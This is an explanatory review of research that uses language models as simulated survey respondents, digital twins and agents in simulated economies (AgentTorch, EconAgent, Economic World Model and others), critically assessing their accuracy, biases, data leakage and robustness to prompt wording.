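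A fast simulation can still follow incorrect rules. The Iceberg paper cites earlier work on epidemics, biosecurity and supply chains as validation, but none of that work tested a labour-market forecast. The study it cites for supply chains is about delaying second doses of a Covid-19 vaccine.

### One answer for a whole group

Asking a language model what each of 8.4 million people would do every week would be far too expensive. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, instead sort people into groups that share characteristics such as age band, gender and income band, which they call archetypes. The method has three steps:

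1. The program describes a typical member of the group to the language model, along with local case numbers, the length of the pandemic and any stimulus payment, and asks whether this person would go to work.
2. It repeats the question several times and uses the share of "yes" answers as a probability.
3. Each simulated person in the group then makes a random draw with that probability.

If two of three answers are "yes", about 67,000 people in a group of 100,000 go to work. With this shortcut, 400 queries were enough to produce a decision for everyone in the city.

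With only three answers per group, though, the probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the language model would answer "yes" half the time, there is a one in four chance that all three answers agree, and then all 100,000 people do the same thing. Simulating more people does not reduce this error, but querying the model more times per group does. The team found that six queries per group worked better than one for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model they used.

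The researchers tested the method on New York City during the pandemic. From December 2020 to March 2021, the simulated changes in people's willingness to work correlated positively with official data in three of the city's five boroughs. The team calls this encouraging, but if each borough's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least three would be positive half the time.

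A forecasting test gave better results. The team calibrated three versions of the model on data up to April 2021, then forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80 weeks. The table gives the square roots of the team's published mean squared errors.

| Simulated people | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million, language model queried by group | 5.0 | 10 |
| 8.4 million, fixed rules | 6.4 | 54 |
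| 300, language model queried for each person | 7.5 | 66 |

Querying by group clearly did best of the three. But if the unemployment errors are in percentage points, as seems likely, even the best version was off by about five points, too much for planning. The test also didn't compare the methods with a simple benchmark such as an autoregression. Chopra lists competition from statistical forecasts as an open problem, and recalls that New York officials often had to choose between models they could interpret and forecasts that might be more accurate. GPT-3.5's training data probably also included text about the months it was helping to forecast, a kind of contamination the team acknowledges.

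Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, examined when such shortcuts work, using answers from a different language model, DeepSeek. Querying by group works when everyone reacts to the same information, such as a citywide case count, and the error shrinks as the number of groups grows. Averaging fails for the spread of infection, which depends on who meets whom. A model in which everyone mixes with everyone overestimated the peak, mainly because real contacts form clusters. AgentTorch's epidemic model avoids this problem by simulating contacts one by one. But the problem could arise in simulations of labour markets, where people's decisions may depend on what happened to their friends and former colleagues.

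Chopra describes a related problem within households. The program draws each person's decision separately, although families make many decisions together. If two partners each have a 50 percent chance of moving to another city for work, separate draws would split up half of such couples.

### News reports, revisions and use by states

Chopra and colleagues state that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen. Many headlines presented the index as a finding about replacing workers.

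| Outlet | How it presented the 11.7 percent |
|---|---|
| Fortune (2025) | AI "can already replace" nearly 12 percent of the workforce |
| Gizmodo | Existing AI can replace 11.7 percent of US labour |
| TechRadar | AI could replace 12 percent of jobs, at a loss of $1.2 trillion in wages |
| TechInformed | A measure of technical capability, not a forecast of layoffs |

Some of these articles corrected the impression further down. TechRadar added that AI would not necessarily replace these workers, and Fortune noted that the index does not forecast layoffs. But Fortune also wrote that the study covers jobs that AI can do at a competitive cost, although the index does not compare costs. Such a comparison would probably lower the figure, since Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be profitable for only 23 percent of exposed tasks.

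The researchers share some of the blame. The original report, dated 16 October 2025, contrasted "tech layoffs" with a much larger "hidden mass" of exposure elsewhere, which encourages readers to expect layoffs there too. A revised version kept the headline numbers but changed "layoffs" to "skills", "technology jobs" to "technology tasks", and "Workforce Exposure" in the title to "Skills-centered Exposure".

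Tennessee has already used the findings in its statewide AI planning, according to PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce*, and Fortune reported that North Carolina and Utah have used them too. Use by those last two states is not independent endorsement, because people from North Carolina's legislature and Utah's Office of AI Policy co-wrote the paper.

States should be careful about comparing their scores. The paper gives Ohio's score as 11.8 percent in one place and 11.3 in another, a discrepancy more than half as large as the gap between Tennessee (11.6 percent) and Virginia (12.5). The breakdown by industry is probably more useful for planning. Iowa and Virginia have almost the same score, but Iowa's exposure is spread over many industries and Virginia's is mostly in finance and technology, so they would need different training programmes if firms did adopt AI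 for this work.

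## Language models as stand-ins for individual people

AgentTorch's shortcut of working out one answer for a whole group is older than language models. In 1960 the Simulmatics Corporation, a company of social scientists, simulated the American electorate for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. *The People Machine* (The Saturday Evening Post, 2018) reports that the company sorted more than 100,000 surveyed voters into 480 types. Digital Trends gives the example "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". The computer took about 40 minutes to work out how the types would react to a change in the candidate's position.

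The campaign's main question was whether Kennedy's Catholicism would lose him votes. The researchers wrote the voters' reactions by hand. For example, they had a third of Catholic Republicans switch to Kennedy, and admitted that this fraction was rather arbitrary. They concluded that his religion had already lost him most of the votes it would. After the election they reported a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated and actual results in states outside the South. That was good for surveys at least two years old, but adding ten points to every predicted vote share would not have changed the correlation. The Computer History Museum's *The People Machine* describes near-universal condemnation when the project became known, and the company lasted only about ten years.

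A simulation built on a language model can represent a particular person instead of a type of person. Much of the evidence that this works is still correlational, and it has the same limitation that correlations had in 1960.

### Ways to build a simulated person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which describes the respondent as, say, a 52-year-old woman from Ohio who finished high school and votes Republican. A digital twin uses much more text about one real person, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of past survey answers. Neither method changes the model's parameters, whereas fine-tuning does so by training the model on many people's real answers.

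A twin's accuracy also depends on the prompt. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed the same households for decades. Twins given the raw list of a person's past survey questions and answers were more accurate than twins given a written summary of the person. Having the model reason before answering made it better at ranking people but didn't bring its answers closer to the ones those people gave.

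### Predicting the average effect of a message

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text and compare the groups' average answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 demographic profiles, showed it each text, and compared its average simulated answers between groups in the same way.

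The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. It also includes a second collection of 15 very large studies, where the correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters.

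This is the best result in the field, but as the economist Steve Bickley points out, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. That error matters for economics. A finance ministry couldn't rely on such predictions to estimate how many people will take up a retraining grant, though a campaign could still use them to choose the better of two leaflets.

GPT-4 also has more trouble with effects that differ between people or situations. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Forecasts of AI's impact depend on these interactions, because a layoff affects a young worker with savings differently from an older one with a mortgage.

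Fine-tuning language models on the results of past experiments improves their predictions of how people will answer. Kolluri and colleagues, whose work Kinzinger and Hartmann review, trained small open models on SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For new experiments, the best model's predicted answers were 26 percent closer to the real distribution than before training, and 13 percent closer than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model. When the training data included other versions of the same experiment, the improvement was 71 percent.

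### Predicting what one person will answer

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of digital twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the test and the games, which shows how consistent people's own responses are over time.

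The study became famous for the claim that its twins matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. The table gives newer results with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, as shares of people's own consistency.

| Method | Survey answers right | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
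| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 percent on the famous measure, and a demographic prompt adds almost nothing. The interview does add information about the individual. But decision trees, a standard statistical method with no language model, reached 72.6 percent using demographics and other survey answers, about the same as the best twins. The twins' main advantage is that they can handle a question nobody has answered yet, whereas the trees have to learn from other people's answers to the same question.

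Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with twins of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

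| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers about each person improved accuracy by 0.002 compared with using demographics alone, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the twins account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for these results. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

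Kinzinger and Hartmann's German twins reached a correlation of 0.59, which seems to contradict this. The choice of questions probably explains the difference. The German twins were tested on questions held back from the same survey that supplied their data, so a twin built from data on a person's job and income might be asked about working hours. The American twins were tested on new studies about unfamiliar subjects. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their interviews explicitly contained the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about another 40%.

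Groups are easier to predict than individuals, but simple methods predict them well too. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real one. On questions held back from surveys of a familiar kind, the simulation's error was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 percent for simply using the national result. The simulation therefore improved on the national result by about one answer in a hundred.

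### Why averages are easier

An invented example shows how a simulation can predict average effects well and individuals badly. Two office workers and two drivers read three messages in favour of a retraining scheme. The table shows how much each message changes their support on a 20-point scale, and the changes their simulated twins predict.

| | Office worker 1 | Office worker 2 | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Average |
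|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A, people | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | **1** |
| Message A, twins | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Message B, people | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | **2** |
| Message B, twins | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | **4** |
| Message C, people | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | **3** |
| Message C, twins | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | **6** |

Across the three messages, the twins' averages correlate perfectly with the real ones but are twice as large. Within each message, the correlation between people and their twins is zero. The twins correctly show which message is strongest, but they also show office workers responding more than drivers, which is false here. They capture none of the differences between one driver and the other.

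Language models predict average effects better than individual responses because the average depends mostly on the message, which the model is given. Personal reasons for liking or disliking the message raise some people's responses and lower others', and these differences largely cancel out in the average. The 0.85 from the survey experiments is compatible with the 0.20 from the twin studies because the first compares experiments and the second compares people. Some error in predicting individuals is unavoidable, since people changed their answers to about a fifth of the questions when asked again two weeks later.

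Comparing two groups removes another kind of error. If twins are 3 points too enthusiastic about retraining regardless of what they read, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the error, but an estimate of how many people support retraining still contains it. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer to a question typically missed the real average by 0.35 standard deviations. By their calculation, that is about as large as the error from asking ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins doesn't reduce this error, because they share the bias.

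Effects aren't always inflated by the same amount, so halving them wouldn't reliably correct them. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, demographic prompts overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best twins by 4.9. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bickley's factor of two, because they divide each effect by the spread of the answers, which is too small among twins. Even so, a forecaster wouldn't know which correction to use for a new question.

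### Reduced variety, political skew and leaked results

Digital twins resemble one another more than people do. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey data, the spread of the twins' answers was 70 percent of the spread of people's answers when the prompts used demographics, and 87 percent when they used interviews and surveys.

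When simulated people vary less than real people, the error matters most for unusual behaviour. Suppose willingness to change occupation follows a bell curve, and only people at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average do so. That is 6.7 percent of real people. If the simulated spread is 70 percent of the real one, only 1.6 percent of simulated people pass the same threshold, so a simulation with the right average would still miss about three quarters of the moves.

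The evidence on political skew is less consistent. Columbia DAPLab, the research group behind the twin dataset, describes a "blue-shift" in which more detailed profiles of a person lead to more progressive answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. But Bickley reports that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples in the survey experiments. Park and colleagues found almost no average political lean with Claude Opus 5.5.

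A simulation that doesn't lean to one side on average can still exaggerate how divided people are. In Park and colleagues' sample, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26, compared with 0.57 among twins built from demographics and 0.38 among the best twins. The Pew chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* also reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A simulated debate about taxing AI companies would therefore probably split more along party lines than a real one.

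Another problem, leakage, makes the tests themselves unreliable. A language model may have read the results of a famous experiment during training, so it can repeat them without predicting anything. Peng and colleagues tested this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a newly designed one.

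The 0.90 correlation for unpublished studies is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the survey-experiment results. Making forecasts in advance also guards against leakage. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted people's overall pattern of answers before any of them had responded. Tests on economic history lack these safeguards because, as in AgentTorch's pandemic test, a model asked about the 2008 crisis or the 2020 lockdown was probably trained on accounts of what households did.

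### Simile and Aaru

Companies are already selling simulated respondents. Three of the researchers on Park's study founded Simile, which raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated respondents to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Park and colleagues disclose their connection to the company and say they designed the study and collected the data before it existed.

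Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 percent, which means little without a benchmark. Using many digital twins doesn't ensure accuracy either, since they may all share a bias.

Aaru, a competitor that raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion in late 2025, had a more public test. It builds simulated voters from census data and feeds them news similar to what real voters like them read. According to the news site Semafor, its simulation predicted a narrow win for Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election, which Donald Trump won. Conventional polls also showed a very close race, so this miss is weak evidence against the method, but it gives no reason to prefer simulated voters to a polling average, the obvious benchmark. Semafor had earlier reported that Aaru came within a few hundred votes of the result in a New York primary, which is equally weak evidence in its favour. A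 proper test would need dozens of races, with the forecasts published beforehand.

There is a safer way to use twins. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing people with simulated answers unreliable and studies how to use predictions alongside human data instead. In one standard version, the researcher surveys a small real sample, measures how far the twins of those people are off on average, and corrects the large simulated sample by that amount. If *r* is the correlation between people and their twins, *n* real answers become worth up to

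*n* / (1 − *r*²)

answers. With a correlation of 0.20, 100 real people are worth 104. With 0.59, they are worth 153. The correction removes the twins' average bias, but the gain is tiny unless the twins can tell individuals apart, which is what they do worst on new subjects.

### From survey answers to decisions about work

Forecasting AI's effects requires knowing what people will do, such as whether a dismissed accountant retrains, moves or spends less. Few of the tests above measure behaviour. The closest are Park and colleagues' five games, in which people decided how much real money to keep, share or risk on trusting a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting people's choices was 0.29 for the twins with the most information, 0.27 for twins with only demographics, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later,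 their own choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

Two hours of interview helped the twins a lot in predicting people's attitudes, but not at all in predicting their decisions about money. Even with the extra information, the twins' average choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most. If this tendency carries over to the labour market, simulated workers would retrain for the best-paid job within reach more readily than real workers, who may dislike going back to school or not know that the job exists. The simulation would then make adjusting to AI look easier than it is.

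Results from field experiments, which measure what people do in real settings, are somewhat more encouraging. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome for roughly 78 percent of several hundred published field experiments, though it did worse on studies about gender or in non-Western countries. This suggests that language models contain some information about behaviour as well as opinions. But GPT-4's training data may have included many of these experiments, and picking the right outcome is much easier than predicting its size.

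Twins are also biased about AI. Peng and colleagues found that they were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented and considered online targeting less intrusive. A simulation that used twins to estimate how quickly workers and customers will accept AI would include this bias from the start. Researchers are already asking simulated people about AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, uses agents built from an OECD survey of adult skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

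The larger difficulty is that nobody has lived through the conditions being forecast. Twins do best when their data contain the answer or something close to it, and fine-tuned models improve most when they have been trained on other versions of the same experiment. An interview from 2024 can show how someone coped with losing a job when similar jobs were available nearby, but it contains much less about what they would do if their whole occupation were shrinking, because they may never have thought about it. Asking them directly wouldn't fully solve this, since people often misjudge how they would act in an unfamiliar situation. A simulation of separate individuals also leaves out how people influence one another.

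Researchers could test how much of this matters without waiting for 2040. The German panel interviewed more than 28,000 people in 2023 and returns to the same people every year. A team could build twins from answers up to 2026, publish predictions of who will change occupation, start a course or cut spending in 2027, and compare their accuracy with that of decision trees trained on earlier years. The most informative cases would be translators, programmers and others whose work AI is already changing. If the twins did no better than the trees for these people, researchers would have little reason to trust twins on a larger disruption.

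## Simulated economies and societies made of language-model agents

Digital twins answer questions one at a time, but a real worker's decision to retrain or save also depends on wages, prices and what other people do. Since 2023, researchers have put language models inside simulated economies, where the agents' decisions change the conditions they all face next. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first, with 100 American households and no firms.

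### One month in EconAgent

Each household has a name, an age, a job and a wage, and GPT-3.5 makes its decisions. At the start of each simulated month, the model receives a prompt about the household's situation. One prompt describes Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York, in February 2001. It includes his expected pay for the month, $84,144.58, and a statement that pay has fallen because of "deflation of the labor market". It also includes last month's spending and taxes, the price of goods, the household's savings and the interest rate. GPT-3.5 returns two numbers between 0 and 1 for the household's willingness to work and the share of its money to spend on essential goods.

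Ordinary code does the rest. If the willingness to work is 0.9, the household works that month with a probability of 90 percent. Each worker produces 168 units of goods, one for every hour, and the government taxes incomes and shares the revenue equally. Suppose that 95 households work and produce 15,960 units, that unsold stock brings the supply to 20,000, and that households want to buy 18,000. The imbalance is

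(18,000 − 20,000) / 20,000 = −10%.

Because there are too many goods, the program cuts each wage by a random amount up to 0.5 percent and the price by up to 1 percent. The households shop in random order, and the next month's prompts contain the new wages and price. Every quarter the program prompts GPT-3.5 to reflect on the state of the economy, and once a year a bank sets the interest rate based on inflation and unemployment.

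Over 20 simulated years, unemployment mostly stayed between 2 and 12 percent, and two textbook patterns appeared: the Phillips curve, in which wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high (correlation −0.619), and Okun's law, in which output grows more slowly when unemployment rises (correlation −0.918). The rule-based models that Li and colleagues ran for comparison fluctuated much more and got the Phillips curve backwards. However, Li and colleagues had to remove the firms that those models normally include and write new rules for when people work. *A basic macroeconomic agent-based model for analyzing monetary regime shifts* (2022) shows that a complete rule-based model can produce both patterns.

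Because EconAgent leaves out firms, no employer can dismiss anyone, and a household is unemployed only when the random draw keeps it from working. Its next prompt includes the words "became unemployed" and a job offer. A model like this can't show how many people employers would replace with AI.

### Patterns the model has read about

Itkin rebuilt EconAgent's economy and replaced the language model with a coin toss, so that every household worked half the time regardless of conditions. Okun's law came out even stronger, with a correlation of −0.998. Every worker produces the same amount, so output falls whenever fewer people work, and any household behaviour would reproduce Okun's law.

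The Phillips curve does depend on behaviour, because no rule in the program links employment directly to wages. Itkin collected thousands of household decisions from another language model, DeepSeek, fitted a simple statistical model to them, and ran the economy with 100 copies of that model. The table shows the resulting correlation between unemployment and wage growth.

| | Inflation described plainly | Inflation described in stronger words |
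|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek answers directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek reasons first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Related models that reasoned first gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84. The correlation also varied with the size of the economy. With one set of decisions, it went from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500. EconAgent's −0.619 therefore reflects its language model, prompt and number of households, and does not measure how Americans behave.

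A more basic problem is that GPT-3.5 was almost certainly trained on many explanations of the Phillips curve. Li and colleagues also put economic keywords into the prompts so that the model would apply economic principles. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may simply come from published research in the training data.

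Producing a Phillips curve is only weak evidence that a simulation captures real behaviour. Suppose that a simulation which does so would produce the curve 95 percent of the time, and one that only repeats economics textbooks would produce it 90 percent of the time. Someone who considers both equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of the first from 50 to just 51 percent after seeing the curve. Cases where history departed from the simple textbook version would be more informative, such as the 1970s, when the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. But the prompts would have to disguise the decade, or the model could reproduce what happened from its training data.

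EconAgent's pandemic test has the same weakness. Li and colleagues added one sentence to the prompts from March 2020 onwards, saying that the government had declared a national emergency because of COVID-19. Simulated unemployment jumped, though not by the same amount as in reality. The sentence didn't mention jobs, so the jump depended on GPT-3.5's existing associations with the pandemic. If the prompts included a similar sentence about powerful AI in 2035, the simulated response would depend on opinions, forecasts and science fiction, because no one has yet written about what happened.

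### Other simulated economies

*LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) is a simulation for designing taxes. Language models act as up to 100 workers, with profiles based on US census data, and decide how much to work. Another language model acts as the government and tries out tax schedules. Some of these schedules produced more total wellbeing than a standard formula from tax theory. However, the simulation calculates this wellbeing, so the result applies to a real economy only if the simulated workers react to taxes as real workers would.

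Researchers have also made these simulations broader and larger. One 2026 simulator combines shopping, travel and social media, and gives each agent a stress level that carries over from one activity to another. A University of Hong Kong project, also from 2026, involves 500 million households. As with digital twins, adding more agents can't correct a bias that they all share.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026) has the most detailed comparison with real data. The researchers modelled households with small neural networks instead of a language model, training them on the US Consumer Expenditure Survey from 2014 to 2018 to predict how households change their spending and working hours. Conventional economic equations then determine wages, output and investment.

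For 2020 to 2024, the predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9 percent. Mi and colleagues calculated this by dividing spending into ranges, taking the smaller of the real and predicted shares in each range, and adding these up. The measure doesn't show whether the right households are in each range. The networks also start from each household's own earlier spending, so predicting no change might have scored well too, but they do not report that comparison.

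Changes in behaviour were much harder to predict. The networks explained only about 22 percent of the variation in how households changed their spending, and 11 percent for working hours. They also predicted that 7 percent of people would work no hours, when the actual share was 24 percent, which is a serious error for anyone studying job losses.

The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8 percent of the actual levels. These levels move slowly, so a simple forecast can also come close. Official figures put US growth at 2.9 percent in 2023 and 2.8 percent in 2024. A forecaster who assumed no growth would have missed output by almost 3 percent, but one who repeated the previous year's growth would have missed by about 0.1 percent.

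A longer test gives a similar result. Mi and colleagues started the model in 2014, calibrated it on 2015 to 2019 and let it run from 2020 to 2024. Their only benchmark was a 1999 model of saving and retirement by the economist Mark Gertler. The last row of the table adds a simpler benchmark, calculated from official growth figures, in which output keeps growing at its average rate for 2015 to 2019.

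| Root mean squared error for US output, 2020–2024 | Annual growth (percentage points) | Level (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic World Model | 2.71 | 2.45 |
| Gertler's model | 2.66 | 3.69 |
| Constant growth | about 2.6 | about 2.3 |

The straight line does at least as well as the simulation on both measures. Most of the error comes from the pandemic, which no economic model could have predicted in 2014. But the one-year forecasts, which each started from the latest data, also missed the 2020 drop.

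When Mi and colleagues manually cut working hours by 8 percent for 2020, simulated output fell by 3.3 percent and then grew by 5.2 percent in 2021, compared with actual growth of 6.1 percent. The rebound is encouraging, but it is a projection conditional on a cut of hypothetical size. Turning points matter most for AI, because forecasters can extend a trend without a simulation.

One experiment does use a language model, as a policy adviser. When the model could test taxes in the simulator before choosing, simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.9 percent higher than when it chose without help, or 10.3 percent higher if a pandemic hit. Because the same simulator produced both the test results and the final GDP figures, this shows that the adviser learned to do well in the simulator, which is much easier than improving a real economy.

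### A simulation of AI and the wage gap

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, used language-model agents to study AI's effects directly. They simulated 1,000 Chinese workers in four types of occupation, each with low, medium or high exposure to AI. For each worker in each simulated year, a language model chooses whether to learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work, based on the worker's situation. Rules then update wages and employment.

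The gap between the best-paid and worst-paid tenths of workers kept widening. This happened in 30 repeated runs and with several language models. Subsidizing training for low-paid workers led more of them to improve their skills and narrowed the gap somewhat.

This result depends on several assumed numbers. In the simulation, workers who gain new skills earn 21 percent more, while those who stay in a highly exposed job earn 25 percent less. If two workers each earn 100 and one follows each path, they end the year earning 121 and 75, so the first earns 61 percent more. The language model affects which path workers take, but a gap is likely as long as some take each. Changing the language model doesn't change these pay assumptions, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems.

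The assumptions are also questionable. The 21 percent comes from the higher pay of people who already have AI skills, some of whom might have earned more anyway. Another rule gives workers in highly exposed jobs a 54 percent chance of moving or leaving. Hu and colleagues took this figure from an estimate of the share of Chinese jobs that AI could replace over several decades, but each round of their simulation represents one year. The model also has no employers whose demand for workers could rise or fall.

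Hu and colleagues compared the simulation's starting population with official statistics. Shares, such as the proportion of workers in each occupation, were within 5 percentage points of the real figures, and wages were within 5 percent. The simulation therefore starts with a realistic population, but this comparison can't show whether real workers would respond to AI as the simulated ones do. A better test would start the model in, say, 2022 and compare its later wages and job changes with what happened to Chinese workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

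### How researchers check these simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether a conversation seemed believable. Some asked a language model to judge the output of other language models. Most drew their conclusions from a single run, although results can differ between runs. Li and colleagues were more careful, running EconAgent five times and also trying it with 300 households.

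About half of the studies made some comparison with objective data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) gives the example of AgentSociety, a platform whose developers compared it with large surveys of social attitudes. But the comparison has to involve the behaviour the model is meant to explain. Realistic conversations about losing a job don't show that a simulation of unemployment gets the number of job losses right.

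Larooij and Törnberg also question what such models can contribute to theory. Schelling's checkerboard model is useful because it is simple enough for anyone to see why segregation appears. The causes of a language model's behavior are hidden among billions of parameters, so simulations built on one lack that clarity, and so far they have not been accurate enough to make up for it.

These simulations are poorly tested partly because repeated runs are expensive. One estimate is that a run with 100 agents would cost $5 with a small model at mid-2025 prices, or $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the small model or $100,000 with the better one. Copies like Itkin's, which cost a few dollars, make repeated runs affordable, but they reproduce the original model's mistakes.

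### Small changes in wording

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed how much an apparently trivial choice, the formatting of a prompt, can matter. Ye and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. They told both agents that they were strategic players who wanted to maximise their own payoff, either in a plain paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning, and ran the ten-round game 30 times with each version.

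| Language model | Difference in cooperation between the two formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 |

Other changes, such as how the program presented the history of the game, had little effect. Researchers can't easily guess which choices matter, so Ye and colleagues propose varying them systematically and reporting which conclusions hold. A study that only suggests hypotheses would need modest checks, while one that advises on policy would need the strictest, run with several language models. Ye and colleagues also distinguish changes in wording, which shouldn't affect the result, from changes in the simulated situation, which may. For example, if polarisation on a simulated social network depends on who knows whom, that may be a real finding about networks.

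Ye and colleagues acknowledge that every scientific method is sensitive to some choices, but point out that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with this. Their proposed audit can't rule out results that are stable but wrong. For example, a model that reliably repeats a textbook would pass. DeepSeek's answers hardly changed with the format, but that doesn't make them more human.

### Realistic totals from unrealistic people

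Comparing simulated groups with real ones in the same situation is a stronger test. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and continued with the one whose overall cooperation was closest to the human data, so its good match on that measure is partly due to selection.

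Cooperation among the agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average and the agents in 29 percent. People also differed much more from one another, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. The agents and people responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. In the fixed networks, replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the ups and downs of cooperation closer to the human pattern. Random choices can evidently make a simulation look more human without making its decisions more realistic.

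Digital twins also varied too little. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found that language-model agents varied less than people.

This matters even when the total is right. Suppose that 30 percent of displaced workers are willing to retrain and do so in the first year, while the rest never will, but a simulation gives every worker a 30 percent chance of retraining each year. The simulation matches the first year's total, but after three years 66 percent of its workers have retrained (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 percent of the real ones. A government that relied on it would expect about half as many people to need other help as actually do.

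### The case for continuing

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models already simulate people well enough for pilot studies and exploration, and that researchers can overcome the main problems: simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, try too hard to please, may give human-like answers for non-human reasons, and may fail in unfamiliar situations.

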